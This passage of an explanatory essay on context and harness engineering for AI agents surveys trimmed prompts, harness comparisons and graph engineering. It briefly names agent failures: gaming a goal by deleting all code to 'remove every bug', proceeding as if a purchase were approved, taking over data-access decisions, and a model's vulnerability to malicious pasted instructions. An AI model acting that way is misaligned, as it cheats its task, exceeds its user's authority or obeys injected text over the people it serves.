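Several developers have cut prompts and tools as models improved. Anthropic removed most of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models. *New context engineering challenges in late 2026* (Chase, 2026) describes how the web-hosting company Vercel removed 80% of its agent's tools and relies mainly on the command line. Chase, who heads LangChain, a company that sells software for building agents, reports that some engineers now believe "all the hard problems are solved", and he partly agrees. Developers have settled on summaries for long threads, files for large tool results, skills, tool search and sub-agents.

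Someone still has to build the harness that contains the settled techniques, and the choice of harness may still matter. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) cites a test that ran one model in eight harnesses on the same 25 tasks. Success ranged from 68% (17 tasks) to 88% (22 tasks). Chance could produce that gap if each harness ran each task once (p = 0.17), and comparing the best and worst of eight makes a large gap more likely. The test is weak evidence that the harness makes a difference, but Zaninotto read 57 publications, audited 246 code repositories and found almost nothing else that anyone had properly measured.

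The new problems Chase describes come from agents that run all the time and work towards goals. If a sub-agent finishes a two-hour search while the main agent is waiting for a user to approve a purchase, the harness has to decide whether to wake the main agent, hold the result until the user answers, or add it to the context with a note that the purchase is still pending. If it adds the result without the note, the model may continue as though the user had approved. Chase offers no general solution. His other open questions include how often an agent should interrupt its user, which details it should remember, and how to state a goal so that the agent can't cheat, for example by deleting all the code when told to remove every bug.

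Model updates also break setups that worked before. GPT-6.2 changed how OpenAI's API preserves a model's reasoning when a program edits the start of a conversation, so developers who edit histories have a migration guide to follow. Claude Opus 5.5 is vulnerable to malicious instructions in pasted text. Developers have to add rules and checks for problems like these, while some older rules and checks become unnecessary.

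### The case that the need is permanent

When the publisher O'Reilly first discussed a handbook on context engineering with Breunig in June 2025, it asked how he knew the subject wouldn't be obsolete within weeks. He answered that giving AI clear, consistent instructions without noise would always be a challenge, however good models get. People are intelligent, he argues, and still struggle to convey instructions and ideas to one another. He adds that the way companies build and train models creates failures that a human reader wouldn't have. Breunig is editing the handbook, so he has an interest in the answer.

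The comparison with people supports only part of his conclusion. It shows that a capable reader can't make up for a request that leaves out the essential point, but not that anyone will need tool-result clearing or a compaction threshold in ten years. A capable reader also copes with bad instructions by guessing the intention or asking a question, as von Csefalvay saw happening with prompts.

The two disagree mainly about whether agents will be able to get missing information themselves. Agents can largely do this already for a company's public prices. But if a buyer won't deal with firms that outsource, someone has to tell the lead agent, which then has to pass it on. Permissions are a harder case, because an agent that decided for itself which sources to trust and which data to open would take over a decision that its user may want to keep.

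### Harness, loop and graph engineering

As agents have grown, new names for the work have appeared. Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, arrange them in a sequence and summarise the middle of it as

Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness).

The table applies their definitions to the earlier task of comparing four battery suppliers.

| Label | What it covers | A decision in the battery task |
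|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | the wording of instructions | how a brief asks for the delivery date |
| Context engineering | which information the model has | whether the brief includes the rule on outsourcing |
| Harness engineering | tools, memory, skills and other resources | whether sub-agents can save the pages they read |
| Loop engineering | the cycle of planning, acting, checking and adapting | whether a sub-agent must confirm a date in another source before it stops |
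| Graph engineering | the tasks, agents and stored state of a whole system, and the links between them | which reports the comparison must wait for, and what to redo if one fails |

Graph engineering is Feng and colleagues' own proposal. They argue that a single agent has to fit every part of a job into one context and mostly one sequence, so the parts compete for space and a failure in one is hard to isolate. A graph makes the dependencies between parts explicit, so a program can run independent parts at once and restart only the one that failed. The experiments on teams of agents suggest that this helps when the parts are independent and does harm otherwise.

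Writers disagree about the boundaries between these labels. Feng and colleagues place tools and memory under harness engineering, while Mei and colleagues, in their 2025 survey, count tool definitions and memory among the six parts of the context. Zaninotto includes both the context and the control loops in harness engineering. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, treats the harness as something that AI systems could improve for themselves, as the coding agent in Meta-Harness did, so harness engineering can also describe work that a model does.

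Some of the work under the newer names, such as restarting a failed sub-agent, limiting its running time or blocking a payment, does not depend on what any model reads. But each link in a graph carries text from one context to another, and someone has to decide what that text includes. In the battery example, even a perfect graph would have lost the rule on outsourcing if the briefs had left it out.

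The older term, "context engineering", may fall out of use before the practice does. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) regularly reviews and rates techniques. It moved context engineering from "Assess" in November 2025 to "Adopt" the following April, calling it a foundational concern in the design of AI systems. The current edition doesn't include it, but Thoughtworks says it lacks the time to review old entries continuously and that recent ones are probably still relevant.
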